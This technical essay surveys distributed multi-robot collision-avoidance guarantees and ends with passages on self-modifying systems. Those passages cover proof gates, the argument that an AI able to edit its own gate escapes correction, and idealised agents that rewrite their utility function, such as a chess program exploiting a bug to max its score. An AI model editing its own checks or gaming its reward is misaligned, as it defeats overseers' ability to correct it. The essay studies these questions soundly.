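Robots can use acknowledgements instead of relying on a known limit on delay. In *Unsynchronized Distributed Motion Planning with Safety Guarantees under Second-Order Dynamics*, Grady (2011) considers robots whose replanning cycles have equal length but start at different times. Their clocks run at the same rate, but the offsets between them are unknown. Each robot announces its next plan and a fallback, as in the later protocol by Bekris and colleagues.

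Near the end of each cycle, a robot checks its candidate plans, each of which includes a fallback, against everything its neighbours have announced. If a new message arrives during this check, the robot discards the candidates and takes the fallback it announced earlier. The safety proof is by induction over cycles. When a robot starts a new cycle, its neighbours are partway through theirs. It has their current plans and fallbacks, and may choose only a plan compatible with both. Each neighbour later either chooses under the same restriction or takes a fallback that the first robot has already allowed for.

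This version of the proof assumes that messages arrive instantly. To handle delays, Grady adds a rule that a robot follows a new plan only after its neighbours have acknowledged it. The later protocol also includes this rule, but Grady only sketches the proof for delayed messages. In simulations with up to 48 robots, there were no collisions when robots used fallbacks. The simulations left out the acknowledgements because messages in the simulator arrived quickly, so they provide no evidence about long delays.

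The robots in this scheme can't sense one another. Grady points out that if communication fails completely, a robot driving towards a stationary one never learns that it is there and has no reason to stop. Acknowledgements don't help, because a robot waits for them only from neighbours it already knows about. The theorem therefore assumes reliable communication within a known radius, large enough for the robots to make contact while they can still avoid each other.

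### Negotiating with old messages

Vehicles in some fleets plan their trajectories jointly, exchanging drafts until they agree. A common method is consensus ADMM (the alternating direction method of multipliers). In each round, every vehicle computes a trajectory for itself and its neighbours. The method then averages the different versions of each trajectory, and a running penalty pushes the vehicles towards that average in the next round.

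*Delay-Aware Distributed Multi-Robot Motion Planning* (Tajbakhsh, Saravanos and colleagues, 2025) describes how delay distorts this process. The average gives old and new drafts the same weight, so the measured disagreement includes differences that exist only because some drafts are old, and the running penalty accumulates those differences each round. The paper's remedy is to divide each draft's weight by one plus its age in rounds. If a current draft puts a vehicle at 2 metres and a three-round-old draft puts it at 6, the plain average is 4 metres and the weighted average is 2.8.

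In a simulation where cars swap places across a circle, each communication link had a 60% chance per round of starting an interruption. The weighted method succeeded in 9 of 10 runs and the standard method in 4. A version that automatically retunes the strength of the penalty succeeded in none. The inflated disagreement caused it to enforce agreement less strictly, so it did worse than a fixed setting. Tajbakhsh and colleagues state that their method is not guaranteed to converge. It makes agreement on a safe plan more likely, but a fleet would still need a separate check and a fallback for when it fails.

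### What a bound on collision probability means

When errors have no hard limit, a designer may still be able to limit the probability of a collision. *Toward Verifiable Real-Time Obstacle Motion Prediction for Dynamic Collision Avoidance* (Kurtz and Lin, 2018) trains a neural network during the flight on an obstacle's recent movements. For each of the next m time steps, the network predicts an ellipse that should contain the obstacle, and the drone picks a velocity that avoids all the ellipses. If such a velocity exists and the obstacle stays inside its ellipses for all m steps with probability θ, the probability of a collision over those steps is at most 1 − θ, because a collision can happen only when the obstacle leaves an ellipse.

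The proof needs one correction. As printed, the rule excludes a velocity only if the drone's whole safety disc would lie inside an ellipse, so an ellipse too small to contain the disc would exclude nothing. The bound follows if the rule instead excludes every velocity for which any part of the disc would touch an ellipse.

Kurtz and Lin extend the bound to larger groups. If two drones both use the method, they can collide only if each mispredicts the other, and Kurtz and Lin multiply the probabilities of the two errors to get (1 − θ)². The table gives their bounds for θ = 0.99, next to the bounds that hold however the errors are related.

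| Situation | Published bound | At θ = 0.99 | Without independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone, one obstacle | 1 − θ | 1% | 1% |
| Two drones avoiding each other | (1 − θ)² | 0.01% | 1% |
| One drone, 10 obstacles | 1 − θ¹⁰ | 9.6% | 10% |
| 10 drones avoiding one another | 1 − (2θ − θ²)⁴⁵ | 0.45% | 45% |

The exponent 45 is the number of pairs among 10 drones. With 100 drones there are 4,950 pairs, and the published bound rises from 0.45% to 39%. At θ = 0.8, the bound is 84% even with 10 drones, which is too weak to be useful.

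Kurtz and Lin justify the multiplication by noting that each drone makes its predictions without knowing the other's. But both predictions can still fail together, either because a gust pushes both drones off course or because one drone swerves unexpectedly and the other swerves in response. If the two errors always occurred together, the chance of a collision could be as high as 1%, a hundred times the published bound. Independence matters much less for one drone among many obstacles, because adding up the separate risks, which doesn't require independence, gives almost the same figure.

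The bounds also cover only m steps, and the simulations used m = 10. If 10 steps last 5 seconds, an hour contains 720 such periods, and a bound of 0.01% for each allows a collision probability of up to 7.2% over the hour.

All these figures depend on θ, which Kurtz and Lin estimate by statistical model checking. They run simulations until a statistical test accepts or rejects a proposed value. In their example, without added measurement noise, the test accepted 0.8 and rejected 0.85, with a 10% chance of error in either direction. The simulated obstacle moved at random on a grid, which they regard as the worst case because random motion has no pattern to learn. An obstacle that follows a regular pattern for a while and then breaks it may be worse, because the network will have learned to predict small ellipses.

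## What happens when some vehicles do not follow the shared rule?

Even with perfect data, a vehicle can collide with a neighbour that follows a different rule. The neighbour may come from another maker, have a human driver, be faulty, or ignore other vehicles. In all these cases reciprocity fails, and the designer has to decide what to assume instead.

### The price of an unhelpful neighbour

The barrier function that allows for braking assumes that both vehicles brake. The earlier pair are 5 metres apart, must stay at least 1 metre apart, and can each brake at up to 1 metre per second squared. If the other vehicle brakes at b metres per second squared, with b negative when it speeds up, the greatest safe closing speed is √(2 × (1 + b) × 4) metres per second.

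| What the other vehicle does | b | Greatest safe closing speed |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes fully | 1 | 4 m/s |
| Holds its speed | 0 | 2.8 m/s |
| Accelerates at half its limit | −0.5 | 2 m/s |
| Accelerates at its limit | −1 | None |

Wang and colleagues use the formula with b = 0 for obstacles that move at constant velocity. In the last row, the first vehicle can accelerate away only as hard as the second accelerates toward it, so the closing speed never falls. If that speed is above zero, the gap eventually closes unless the second vehicle reaches its top speed first.

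If a vehicle is closing at 4 metres per second on a neighbour that holds its speed, and starts braking 5 metres away, it will still be closing at 2.8 metres per second when the gap reaches 1 metre, even if it brakes as hard as it can. To allow for such a neighbour, it would have to start braking at 9 metres.

### Different settings of one rule

Some differences between vehicles are harmless. In *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016) let robots use different values of γ, the constant that sets how quickly a vehicle may approach the limit of the safe set. When both robots satisfy their shares of the constraint, the pair behaves as if both used a weighted average of the two values. If the robots have equal braking ability and use values of 1 and 0.1, the average is 0.55. The safety theorem holds for any positive γ, including this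 average.

Braking limits need more care, because each vehicle has to know how hard its neighbour can brake. Wang and colleagues prove that the vehicles stay safe with wrong estimates as long as none of them overestimates a neighbour's braking. Suppose vehicle A can brake at 1 metre per second squared and B at 0.5. When they are 5 metres apart, their greatest safe closing speed is 3.5 metres per second. If A assumes B can brake at 2 metres per second squared, A's filter permits a closing speed of 4.9 metres per second, which is unsafe. If A assumes 0.25, the filter permits 3.2, which is safe but slightly slower than necessary.

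In their method, each robot therefore first assumes that a neighbour has the lowest braking limit any neighbour could have, and raises this estimate only when it sees the neighbour accelerate harder. This works if the measurements are accurate and the limit stays the same. A noisy measurement or a newly wet floor could leave the estimate too high.

One test of the method used three small robots that could accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and a larger one that could manage 0.5. The robots had to swap corners of a rectangle. The small ones turned aside while the large one kept going, as intended, because the method gives a small robot 80% of the work of avoiding a collision with the large one. All four robots followed the same form of rule, so the result covers differences in hardware and settings but does not extend to a robot with a different rule.

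Other recent guarantees have the same limit. *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms* (2025) replaces messages with rules that all the robots share. It leaves mixed types of robot to future work, but says the method should extend to them, at least where onboard sensors can identify a neighbour's type.

### Two safe rules that fail together

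Two rules can each be safe when every vehicle in a fleet follows the same one, but unsafe when mixed. For example, a vehicle that always passes on the right could collide with an oncoming vehicle that always passes on the left.

The failure can also be hidden in a fallback maneuver. Under the reserved-disc rule of Pallottino and colleagues, an aircraft that has to wait circles to the right. Another maker could build a fleet that circles to the left, and the same proof would hold for that fleet with left and right swapped.

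Suppose an aircraft from each fleet is flying north, side by side and 42 metres apart. Each has a turning radius of 20 metres, and they must stay at least 2 metres apart. The western aircraft's rule is to circle right, and the eastern one's is to circle left. Each planner assumes that the other aircraft follows the same rule as its own aircraft and would circle away from it. The two reserved discs would then just touch, which both rules permit. But if both aircraft start to circle, they turn towards each other. After a quarter of a circle they are nose to nose with 2 metres between them, and then they collide. If both had used the same rule, they would have stayed 42 metres apart.

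Neither maker could have found this problem by testing its own fleet. They would have had to compare their rules or fly the two fleets together.

### Überlingen

The collision over Überlingen in southern Germany happened in much the same way. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger aircraft were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet. Both carried TCAS, which advises one crew to climb and the other to descend. The times below, in UTC, come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau.

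| Time | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warned of traffic | TCAS warned of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller began an instruction to descend to 35,000 feet | No instruction |
| 21:34:56 | The pilot started down; TCAS advised a climb | TCAS advised a descent, and the pilot followed about two seconds later |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeated the instruction | Descending |
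| 21:35:10 | Descending | TCAS advised a faster descent |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advised a faster climb | Descending |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the first advice to climb three seconds after it came. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed only TCAS or only the controller. TCAS instructed the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. The controller gave an instruction only to the Tupolev, telling it to descend. The Tupolev lost about 1,100 feet before the collision, so it would have passed roughly that far below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. But the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

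The controller did not know about the TCAS advice. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision, while he was dealing with a third aircraft on another frequency, and he later said he had not noticed the message. The Tupolev's crew did not take into account that TCAS had probably just told the Boeing to descend.

The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending against the TCAS advice. It also found that the international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the crew had no single clear rule to follow. Its main recommendation was that pilots should follow TCAS whatever the controller says, and should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to its advice. The bureau also recommended that aircraft automatically transmit TCAS advice to controllers.

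### Planning for the worst

When a designer can't rely on another vehicle to follow the shared rule, one option is to assume only that the vehicle stays within its physical limits. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability does this by treating an encounter as a game between a vehicle that tries to avoid a collision and an opponent that tries to cause one. *Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Spacecraft Collision Avoidance* (2026) applies this method to two satellites in the same circular orbit.

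*Reachability-based Safe Planning for Multi-Vehicle Systems with Multiple Targets* (Shih and El Ghaoui, 2021) describes the computation for a pair of vehicles. The example vehicles move at constant speed and can only steer, so the relative state x consists of two numbers for relative position and one for the difference in heading.

1. The computer marks every relative state in which the vehicles are too close. These states form the danger zone Z.
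2. It works backwards in time. A state is unsafe if, whatever the first vehicle does, the second has a reply that eventually takes the pair into Z.
3. It gives each state a safety level V(x), which is positive for safe states and falls to zero at the edge of the unsafe set.

The unsafe states form the backward reachable set. The second vehicle may react at once to what the first does, but cannot foresee its later choices. Write g for the rate of change of the relative state, which depends on both vehicles' commands, uᵢ and uⱼ. The gradient ∇V shows how V varies from one state to the next, so ∇V · g is the rate at which the safety level changes. At the edge of the set, the first vehicle must use the command that achieves

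max over uᵢ of (min over uⱼ of ∇V(x) · g(x, uᵢ, uⱼ)).

This command has the best worst-case outcome. At the edge of the unsafe set, the opponent cannot push V below zero against it, because a state from which the opponent could do so whatever the vehicle did would already belong to the unsafe set.

If a vehicle starts outside the set and uses this command whenever it reaches the edge, it will never collide with the other vehicle, whatever that vehicle does within its limits. Away from the edge, the planner can choose any command. The computer calculates V in advance, so the vehicle only has to look up the value for its current state.

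The guarantee holds only if the assumed limits are correct. If the opponent can turn more sharply than the model allows, the computed set is too small, and the vehicle may start evading too late.

### More than two vehicles

The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid values for each variable, the grid for two steering vehicles has a million points. Three vehicles have six relative variables, so their grid has a trillion points, and the grid for four has a million trillion. *Fast Reachable Set Approximations via State Decoupling Disturbances* (2016) put the practical limit at just under five variables.

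Results for separate pairs can't just be combined, because the best way to avoid one neighbour may lead towards another. *Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming* (2016) solves this for three vehicles by using a small optimisation problem to assign who avoids whom. In each pair, at most one vehicle avoids the other, and no vehicle has to avoid more than one other. If all three pairs are close to danger, vehicle 1 avoids 2, vehicle 2 avoids 3, and vehicle 3 avoids 1, so every pair has one vehicle using its worst-case command.

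Shih and El Ghaoui give a general condition for this to work. Each assignment has a reward, and the reward for each assignment needed in this circle must exceed the combined positive rewards for the three assignments that run the other way. Dropping a needed assignment then never increases the total reward.

With four vehicles there are six pairs but only four vehicles to do the avoiding, so the same scheme can leave two pairs with neither vehicle avoiding the other. Even with three vehicles, the scheme again depends on reciprocity, because vehicle 1 does nothing to avoid vehicle 3 and relies on vehicle 3 to avoid it.

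Shih and El Ghaoui extend the guarantee to any number of vehicles by grouping them into a few teams. Members of a team start with the same heading and apply the same command at every moment, so the distances between them never change. Each team moves like one large vehicle, and the three-vehicle method keeps three teams apart. In a simulation with 15 vehicles, each step took 0.018 seconds on average.

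The teams need a lot of room. The vehicles in that simulation had to stay 2 units apart, and the outer members of each team flew just over 2 units from its centre. The centres of two teams therefore had to stay more than 6 units apart. A vehicle also has to follow its team to the others' targets until it has visited its own. One vehicle with a single target belonged to a team with six. A gust that turned one member would break the formation that the proof depends on. Vehicles that have finished stay at their last target, and the method no longer includes them in collision avoidance.

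Planning for drones in order of priority takes less computation than planning for all of them together. *Provably Safe and Robust Drone Routing via Sequential Path Planning* (Chen, Bansal and colleagues, 2017) gives each drone a fixed rank. The first drone plans as if it were alone, and each later one treats those ranked above it as moving obstacles. With three variables per drone and 100 values for each variable, planning for ten drones together would need 10⁶⁰ grid points, while planning in sequence needs ten computations over a million points each, repeated for successive moments in time.

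The method still plans for the worst case, which now comes from the wind. Each drone reserves enough space and time to stay inside its reservation under the strongest disturbance in the model. When Chen and colleagues simulated drones over San Francisco and the Bay Area, the drones formed lanes whose number and spacing depended on the strength of the disturbances.

The proof requires higher-ranked drones to fly as planned, because they ignore the drones below them. *Safe Sequential Path Planning Under Disturbances and Imperfect Information* (2016) points out that a lower-ranked vehicle needs some knowledge of how higher-ranked vehicles choose their commands. *Robust Sequential Path Planning Under Disturbances and Adversarial Intruder* (2016) extends the method to a hostile vehicle from outside the scheme, but the drones in the scheme must still cooperate.

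### Vehicles that freeze

Worst-case planning can leave a vehicle unable to move. Suppose a delivery robot crosses a walkway 4 metres wide at 1 metre per second. The crossing takes 4 seconds, in which a person walking at 1.5 metres per second can cover 6 metres. If the robot assumes that anyone might head for it, it can set off only when nobody is within 6 metres of its path. On a busy walkway that may never happen, even though most people would have walked round the robot.

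Even waiting does not guarantee separation from a person who walks faster than the robot and is determined to reach it. On an open floor, that person can catch the robot from any distance, so the backward reachable set contains every state. The designer can promise only that the robot will be standing still when the person reaches it.

One remedy is to assume that the other driver has fewer options. *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations* (2022) learns from data how human drivers avoid collisions, and restricts the reachability computation to that kind of behaviour. The resulting rule is less cautious than other common ones. It protects against the worst that ordinary drivers do, but not against a driver who is asleep. The paper leaves tests in which the rule controls a car to future work.

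### Vehicles that always yield

People can also take advantage of a cautious vehicle. If pedestrians learn that it always stops, they lose nothing by stepping in front of it instead of waiting. If someone steps out every 3 seconds and takes 4 seconds to clear the vehicle's path, the path is never free and the vehicle never moves.

Wang and colleagues simulated two robots with conflicting goals. The one with the larger γ went straight ahead while the other moved round it. Both were safe, but the first had the shorter trip, so each fleet operator has a reason to choose a larger γ. If all operators do this, no vehicle gains priority, and all the vehicles brake later and harder.

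Under a velocity rule, the same competition between vehicles can end in a collision, because their shares of the correction may no longer add up to the full amount needed to avoid one.

One approach is to make vehicles take turns, as in the street-grid protocol of Cai and colleagues, where the car that has waited longest gets priority in the next conflict. This works only among vehicles that obey the protocol. Another is to set a right of way in law and penalise those who ignore it, so that a car does not have to yield whenever someone pushes in. Enforcement then requires evidence of who failed to meet their responsibility. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a model of shared responsibility intended partly for analysing unsafe driving after the event.

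### Unequal shares of responsibility

Depending on the encounter, a designer can expect the other vehicle to do some share of the work of avoiding a collision, between none and half. The simplest way to set that share is by what each vehicle can physically do. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) measures the greatest acceleration that each robot can produce directly away from the other. This depends on direction, since many robots can brake harder than they can swerve.

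Suppose vehicles A and B together need 1.2 metres per second squared of separating acceleration, and A can supply at most 1 and B at most 0.5. An equal split would require 0.6 from each, which B cannot deliver. A's share must be at least 58% to keep B within its limit, and at most 83% to keep A within its own. The method keeps the share within this range. If the pair needed more than 1.5, no split would work because that is the most they can supply together.

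Designers can also let the shares express priority. *Responsibility-associated Multi-agent Collision Avoidance with Social Preferences* (Lyu, Luo and Dolan, 2022) adapts social value orientation, a measure of how selfish a person is, to set the shares for each pair of vehicles. It reports a safety proof and simulations that include cars merging onto a motorway. *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025) assigns the shares by auction instead. Under either scheme, a selfish vehicle does less to avoid a collision and its neighbour accounts for this by doing more, but both vehicles must still use the same division.

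Human drivers have not agreed to any division of responsibility for avoiding collisions, so their share has to be estimated from how they drive. *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (2024) defines responsibility as a driver's willingness to depart from what they would otherwise do to avoid a collision. Cosner and colleagues use real driving data to learn shares that vary with the traffic scene, to avoid the excessive caution of worst-case assumptions.

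A learned share describes what drivers have tended to do, but the next driver may do nothing. In the example at the start of this section, suppose one vehicle has a human driver and the two are closing at 3 metres per second. If the driver holds their speed, the automated car needs 4.5 metres to bring the closing speed to zero and has only 4. It therefore depends on the driver to slow down, whatever share its filter uses. Below 2.8 metres per second, it could bring the closing speed to zero in time without the driver's help. A designer could use learned shares up to that limit and have the car brake fully when it reaches it, which keeps the guarantee against any driver who does no worse than hold their speed.

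## Which changes can a planner make to its own rule without losing the guarantee?

A planner changes its own rule when it adjusts how much of the avoiding it does as it learns about other drivers. The safety theorems cover vehicles that follow a given rule. If the planner can also choose the rule, following it no longer restricts the vehicle, because the planner can pick a rule that permits the motion it prefers. The theorems then apply only if something limits how the planner can change its rule.

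The general proof by Shah and colleagues works one step at a time and doesn't require the permitted sets and estimates to come from the same formula at every step. A planner can therefore change its rule any number of times, provided that the limit on its changes keeps its permitted set away from the places where it expects the others to be and keeps all the vehicles' estimates correct. The planner can't check the others' estimates of it by itself.

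A planner can change its rule to permit fewer motions, to permit more, or to leave more of the avoiding to its neighbours. It can also change a number in a formula, replace its fallback, or alter the check that every plan must pass.

### Loosening the rule and shifting shares

In the earlier example of buffered Voronoi cells with 1-metre buffers, vehicle A starts at 0 metres and may go as far as the 4-metre mark, while vehicle B starts at 10 metres and may go as far as the 6-metre mark. If A's planner sets its own buffer to zero, A may drive up to the midline at 5 metres. If B then advances to 6 metres, their centres are 1 metre apart instead of the required 2, and the vehicles collide even though B follows the original rule.

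Removing a limit can be harmless if no other vehicle relies on it. Suppose a drone that can fly at 8 metres per second caps its speed at 5 to save battery and tells no other vehicle. It can lift the cap at any time, because its neighbours still allow for 8. If it announces the cap and they start allowing for only 5, it can't safely lift the cap until they allow for 8 again.

A planner can also take more room if a neighbour gives some up. Suppose vehicles A and B are 10 metres apart and must stay at least 2 metres apart, which leaves 8 metres to share. An equal split lets each move 4 metres towards the other. If A takes 70% and B takes 30%, A can move 5.6 metres and B 2.4, which still leaves 2 metres between them. But if A takes 70% while B keeps its 50%, they could end up 0.4 metres apart and collide. B therefore has to reduce its share and confirm that it has done so before A raises its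 own. In the meantime, a fifth of the shared room goes unused, which is safe but slows the vehicles a little.

Two vehicles can't always settle such a trade between themselves. R3R's radio range of 3R + d assumes that all vehicles share one planning radius R. If they have different radii, R₁ for the one that plans earlier and R₂ for the one that plans later, the same proof requires a radio range of at least

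2R₁ + R₂ + d.

With the earlier 50-metre radio range and 2-metre separation distance, equal radii can be 16 metres each. If one vehicle raises its radius to 18 metres, every vehicle it might meet must reduce its radius to 12 metres, because either of the two may plan first. The first vehicle cannot request this reduction, because the condition protects vehicles that are still out of radio range.

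### Editing a number

In the road formula for the safe following distance, b is the least braking that the rear car must apply. For two cars travelling at 20 metres per second, with the earlier values, the required gap is 40.4 metres when b is 4 metres per second squared. If the planner raises b to 6, the rear car's braking term falls from 55.1 to 36.75 metres, and the required gap falls to 22 metres. The wording of the rule does not change, and the car still keeps "the safe distance".

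The edit is safe if the brakes and the road let the car reliably brake at 6 metres per second squared. The proof then holds with the new value, and the car only has to brake harder in an emergency. On a wet road where it can manage only 4, it hits the car ahead at about 12 metres per second (44 kilometres per hour) if that car has braked to a stop at its limit of 8.

Raising b above 8 would require the car to brake at more than 8 metres per second squared to avoid hitting the car ahead, but at no more than 8 so that the car behind can avoid hitting it, and it could not do both.

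Some parameters, such as braking ability b, the longest message delay and the largest sensor error, describe the world. Editing one changes only what the planner assumes, so the planner needs evidence for any less cautious value. Other parameters are design choices, such as γ in the barrier function, which can take any positive value. An operator can't tell from the size of an edit whether the theorem still holds, since it survives a tenfold increase in γ but may not survive a 50% increase in b.

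### When a stricter rule causes a collision

If a planner makes its rule stricter, the proof still holds only while the other vehicles' estimates stay correct, as the convoy of two carts showed. The proof can fail in the same way when a vehicle tightens its rule partway through a manoeuvre that others are relying on.

Suppose A is 10 metres from a crossing and has committed to driving through it at 2 metres per second. It will reach the crossing after 5 seconds, and B has planned to cross the same point after 8. A's planner then adopts a speed limit of 1.25 metres per second and applies it at once. A now arrives after 8 seconds, at the same time as B. If the planner had applied the limit only to later plans, A would have crossed first, as B's plan required.

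A stricter rule can also leave a vehicle without any permitted command. Take the two vehicles that are 5 metres apart, closing at 4 metres per second and each able to brake at 1 metre per second squared. They can just stop 1 metre apart, which is the separation distance in their barrier filters. If both planners now raise that distance to 2 metres, the greatest safe closing speed falls to 3.5 metres per second. The vehicles are then outside the safe set, and no available command satisfies the constraint. They can still stop 1 metre apart by braking fully, but whether they do depends on how their filters respond when no command is permitted. In the simulated drone swarm with late data, a wider margin increased collisions for a related reason, because the filter had to relax its constraints more often.

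The planners could have avoided this by slowing the vehicles before raising the distance. In general, a vehicle should satisfy a stricter rule before the rule takes effect.

### Replacing the fallback

R3R lets a vehicle choose a new fallback every time it replans, and Vielmetti and colleagues allow the planner to compare several backup sets or optimise where the set lies. Each new fallback must pass the same check as the rest of the plan.

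A planner that skips this procedure can cause a collision even if its new fallback would be safe in an empty sky. Suppose two drones must stay 2 metres apart, and their hovering points are 4 metres apart. If one planner changes its fallback from hovering to circling its hovering point at a radius of 3 metres, its drone will come within 1 metre of the other drone's hovering point. The check would have rejected the circle and left the drone with its original fallback.

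### A fleet halfway through a change

An operator can rarely update every vehicle at once, so for a while some vehicles follow the old rule and others the new one. This is safe for some changes, such as raising every buffer in the fleet from 1 metre to 1.25 metres. A pair with only one updated vehicle still stays at least as far apart as the old rule required.

Other changes are unsafe only while some vehicles use the new rule and others still use the old one. Suppose that when a loaded vehicle meets an empty one, the old rule gives the loaded vehicle 75% of the spare room and the empty one 25%. The new rule reverses the shares. Either rule keeps the vehicles at least 2 metres apart if both use it. But if an empty vehicle with the new rule meets a loaded one with the old rule, each takes 75%. With centres at 0 and 10 metres, one may move up to 6 and the other down to 4, so they can collide.

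A fleet of 50 loaded and 50 empty vehicles has 2,500 pairs of one loaded and one empty vehicle. When half of each group has the new rule, 625 of these pairs are in the dangerous combination. A gradual rollout keeps such pairs on the floor for longer, even though it normally limits the damage from a bad update.

The operator can avoid the dangerous combination by first switching the fleet to an intermediate rule that is compatible with both the old rule and the new one. Every vehicle reduces its share to 25%. A vehicle that has done this is safe with one that still follows the old rule, because their shares add up to at most 100%. Once every vehicle has confirmed the reduction, the empty vehicles may raise their shares to 75% in any order. The fleet moves more slowly in the meantime, and a single vehicle that fails to confirm can delay the increase indefinitely.

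Two planners must also not change their rules at the same time based on each other's old values. If A and B each have 25% of the spare room, each can see that half of it is unused. If both take that half, they have 75% each and can collide. R3R prevents the same problem for trajectories by forbidding neighbours to replan at the same time. A fleet with real radios would need a lock or acknowledgements for rule changes as well.

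### A sufficient condition

The R3R proof can be extended to planners that change their own rules. It assumes that a fixed check tests every new plan, and that neighbours neither replan nor change rules at the same moment. Each rule change must then meet three conditions:

1. Every plan that the new rule permits keeps the vehicle inside the region where other vehicles expect it.
2. The vehicle honours its existing commitments, so the new rule applies only to later plans.
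3. The vehicle keeps a fallback that it can actually carry out, and drops it only when a replacement has passed the check.

What other vehicles rely on depends on the method. With buffered Voronoi cells, they rely on the vehicle staying inside its own cell. In R3R, neighbours within radio range rely on the vehicle following its committed trajectory, and vehicles out of range rely on it staying within the planning radius.

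The proof is by induction over events. The original proof has two kinds of event, a vehicle joining the fleet and a vehicle replanning, and this one adds a rule change as a third. Suppose that before some event, every vehicle has a committed trajectory that ends in a fallback, and any two of these trajectories stay at least d apart forever.

When a vehicle changes its rule, the second condition requires it to keep its current trajectory, so all the trajectories remain d apart. When the vehicle next replans, a new plan that passes the check stays clear of its neighbours' trajectories, and the first condition ensures that it also stays clear of vehicles out of range. If no plan passes, the vehicle continues on its old trajectory, which the third condition keeps usable. The trajectories are therefore still d apart after each rule change or replan, so a fleet that starts out safe remains safe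 however many times its planners change their rules.

The table applies the three conditions to the earlier examples.

| Change | Stays where others expect it | Honours commitments | Keeps a working fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the buffer from 1 metre to zero | No | Yes | Yes |
| Take 70% of the spare room before B gives way | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apply a lower speed limit at once | Yes | No | Yes |
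| Raise b from 4 to 6 on a wet road | Yes | Yes | No |
| Raise b from 4 to 6 with brakes that can deliver it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Circle instead of hovering, without a check | Yes | No | No |

The conditions also rule out some harmless changes. If B is half a kilometre away, A can set its buffer to zero without risk, but the change still fails the first condition. A planner could make an exception for distant vehicles only with a proof that it always restores the buffer before another vehicle comes near.

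A simpler arrangement is to publish an outer limit for each vehicle before the fleet starts, such as a buffer of at least 1 metre. The planner can then use any rule stricter than that limit and change it at any time, as long as it meets the second and third conditions. The other vehicles need only the outer limit, and the theorem treats that limit as fixed, rather than the planner's current rule.

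None of this guarantees progress, since a planner that never lets its vehicle move can satisfy all three conditions.

### When the planner can change the check

The induction depends on the check accepting only plans that stay at least d from the neighbours' trajectories. Suppose the planner edits the check to accept plans that come as close as 0.5 metres, which is less than d. The edit doesn't move any vehicle, break any commitment or remove any fallback, so the fleet is just as safe immediately afterwards. But the next plan only has to pass the edited check, so it may bring the vehicle as close as 0.5 metres to a neighbour. Testing each edit only for immediate effects would not reveal this problem.

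A planner can edit its check without losing the guarantee if each new check accepts only plans that the previous one would also have accepted. The latest check then accepts only plans that the original would have accepted, so the proof still works. Raising the distance in the check from 2 to 2.5 metres is such an edit, provided that existing commitments stay in force. Some part of the system has to confirm that each new check is at least as strict as the last. If the planner can edit that part as well, the same failure can occur there.

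*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a general design for systems that modify themselves in this way. A proposer, which may be a person or a language model, submits each change with a proof. A small trusted program, the gate, checks the proof and admits or rejects the change. The gate applies a local test to each change, and the designer proves that any combination of changes that pass the test preserves some global property. The three conditions for vehicles have the same structure.

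In Amin's main example, the system is a tower of interpreters, programs that run other programs. Each level can change how the level below it works, but a gate accepts a change only with a proof that existing programs will behave as before. The gate accepts a change that lets a number be used as a function that multiplies by that number, because ordinary arithmetic is unaffected. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result. The gate's rules can also change, but only through the gate one level up. The one component the system cannot change is the kernel that checks the proofs. Amin presents working code for interpreters, not for vehicles, and leaves open which combinations of system and gate can work at all.

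Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that a gate on self-modification means little if the system can edit all of it. They suggest placing the gate in hardware, in a protected monitor or with an outside approver, but accept that it could also be editable if it had to meet its own standard. The paper is about whether AI systems remain open to correction. Its small experiment measures how well a classifier learns from corrections, so it provides no evidence about gates, but the argument about editable gates applies unchanged to a separation check.

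### Would a planner change its own rule?

A planner that can change its own rule may have no reason to. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies this possibility mathematically for idealised agents. At each step, the agent chooses an action and the policy or utility function it will use next. A policy determines what the agent does in every situation, and a utility function scores the outcomes. The agent adds up future scores, with later ones counting for less.

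The result depends on how the agent evaluates the future.

| Type of agent | Scores the future with | Predicts future actions from | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Either its present or its future policy | Seeks changes that raise the score |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it will have then | Avoids harmful changes |

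A hedonistic agent does best by adopting a utility function that gives every outcome the top score of 1. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, its total is then 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the highest possible, whatever happens in the world. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own utility to 1 permanently. An ignorant agent may damage itself by accident because it doesn't predict that a new policy will change its behaviour.

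Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy a realistic agent adopts acts as well as the original, judged by the original utility function. The proof is by contradiction. If a new policy did worse in some situation that could arise, adopting it would have a lower expected score than keeping the original, so an optimal agent would not have adopted it. An earlier result, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), assumed that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop that assumption, so their theorem also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

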